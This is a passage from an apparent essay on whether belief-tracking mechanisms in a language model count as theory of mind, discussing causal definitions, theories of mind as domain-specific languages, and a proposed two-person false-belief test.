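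One argument against calling the shared machinery theory of mind is that beliefs, unlike photographs, help cause behaviour. Alice will drive to Elm Avenue because she wants tacos and thinks the truck is there, but she will change her mind if Bob phones to say it has moved. Muchovej and colleagues define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and a mechanism that only detects a mismatch and retrieves an old location is not such a model.

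However, theory of mind is an ability that can depend on parts with other uses. Even if Mitchell is right about the brain, people can still attribute beliefs. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks" that combine into statements like "Alice knows that Bob wants tacos". Programmers usually build specialised languages as libraries in a general-purpose language such as Python. Such a library is specialised because its terms and the rules for combining them apply to one subject, even though everything it is built on is general-purpose.

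By this standard, the heads can be general as long as the model combines their output with information about who saw what and what each person wants. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing texts with separate stored values for Alice and Bob. For example, Alice might have last seen the truck on Elm Avenue and Bob on Juniper Lane, while it is now somewhere else. Both of their beliefs are out of date, so a signal that only marks a mismatch would be the same for both. The model would need something more to predict that they will look on different streets.
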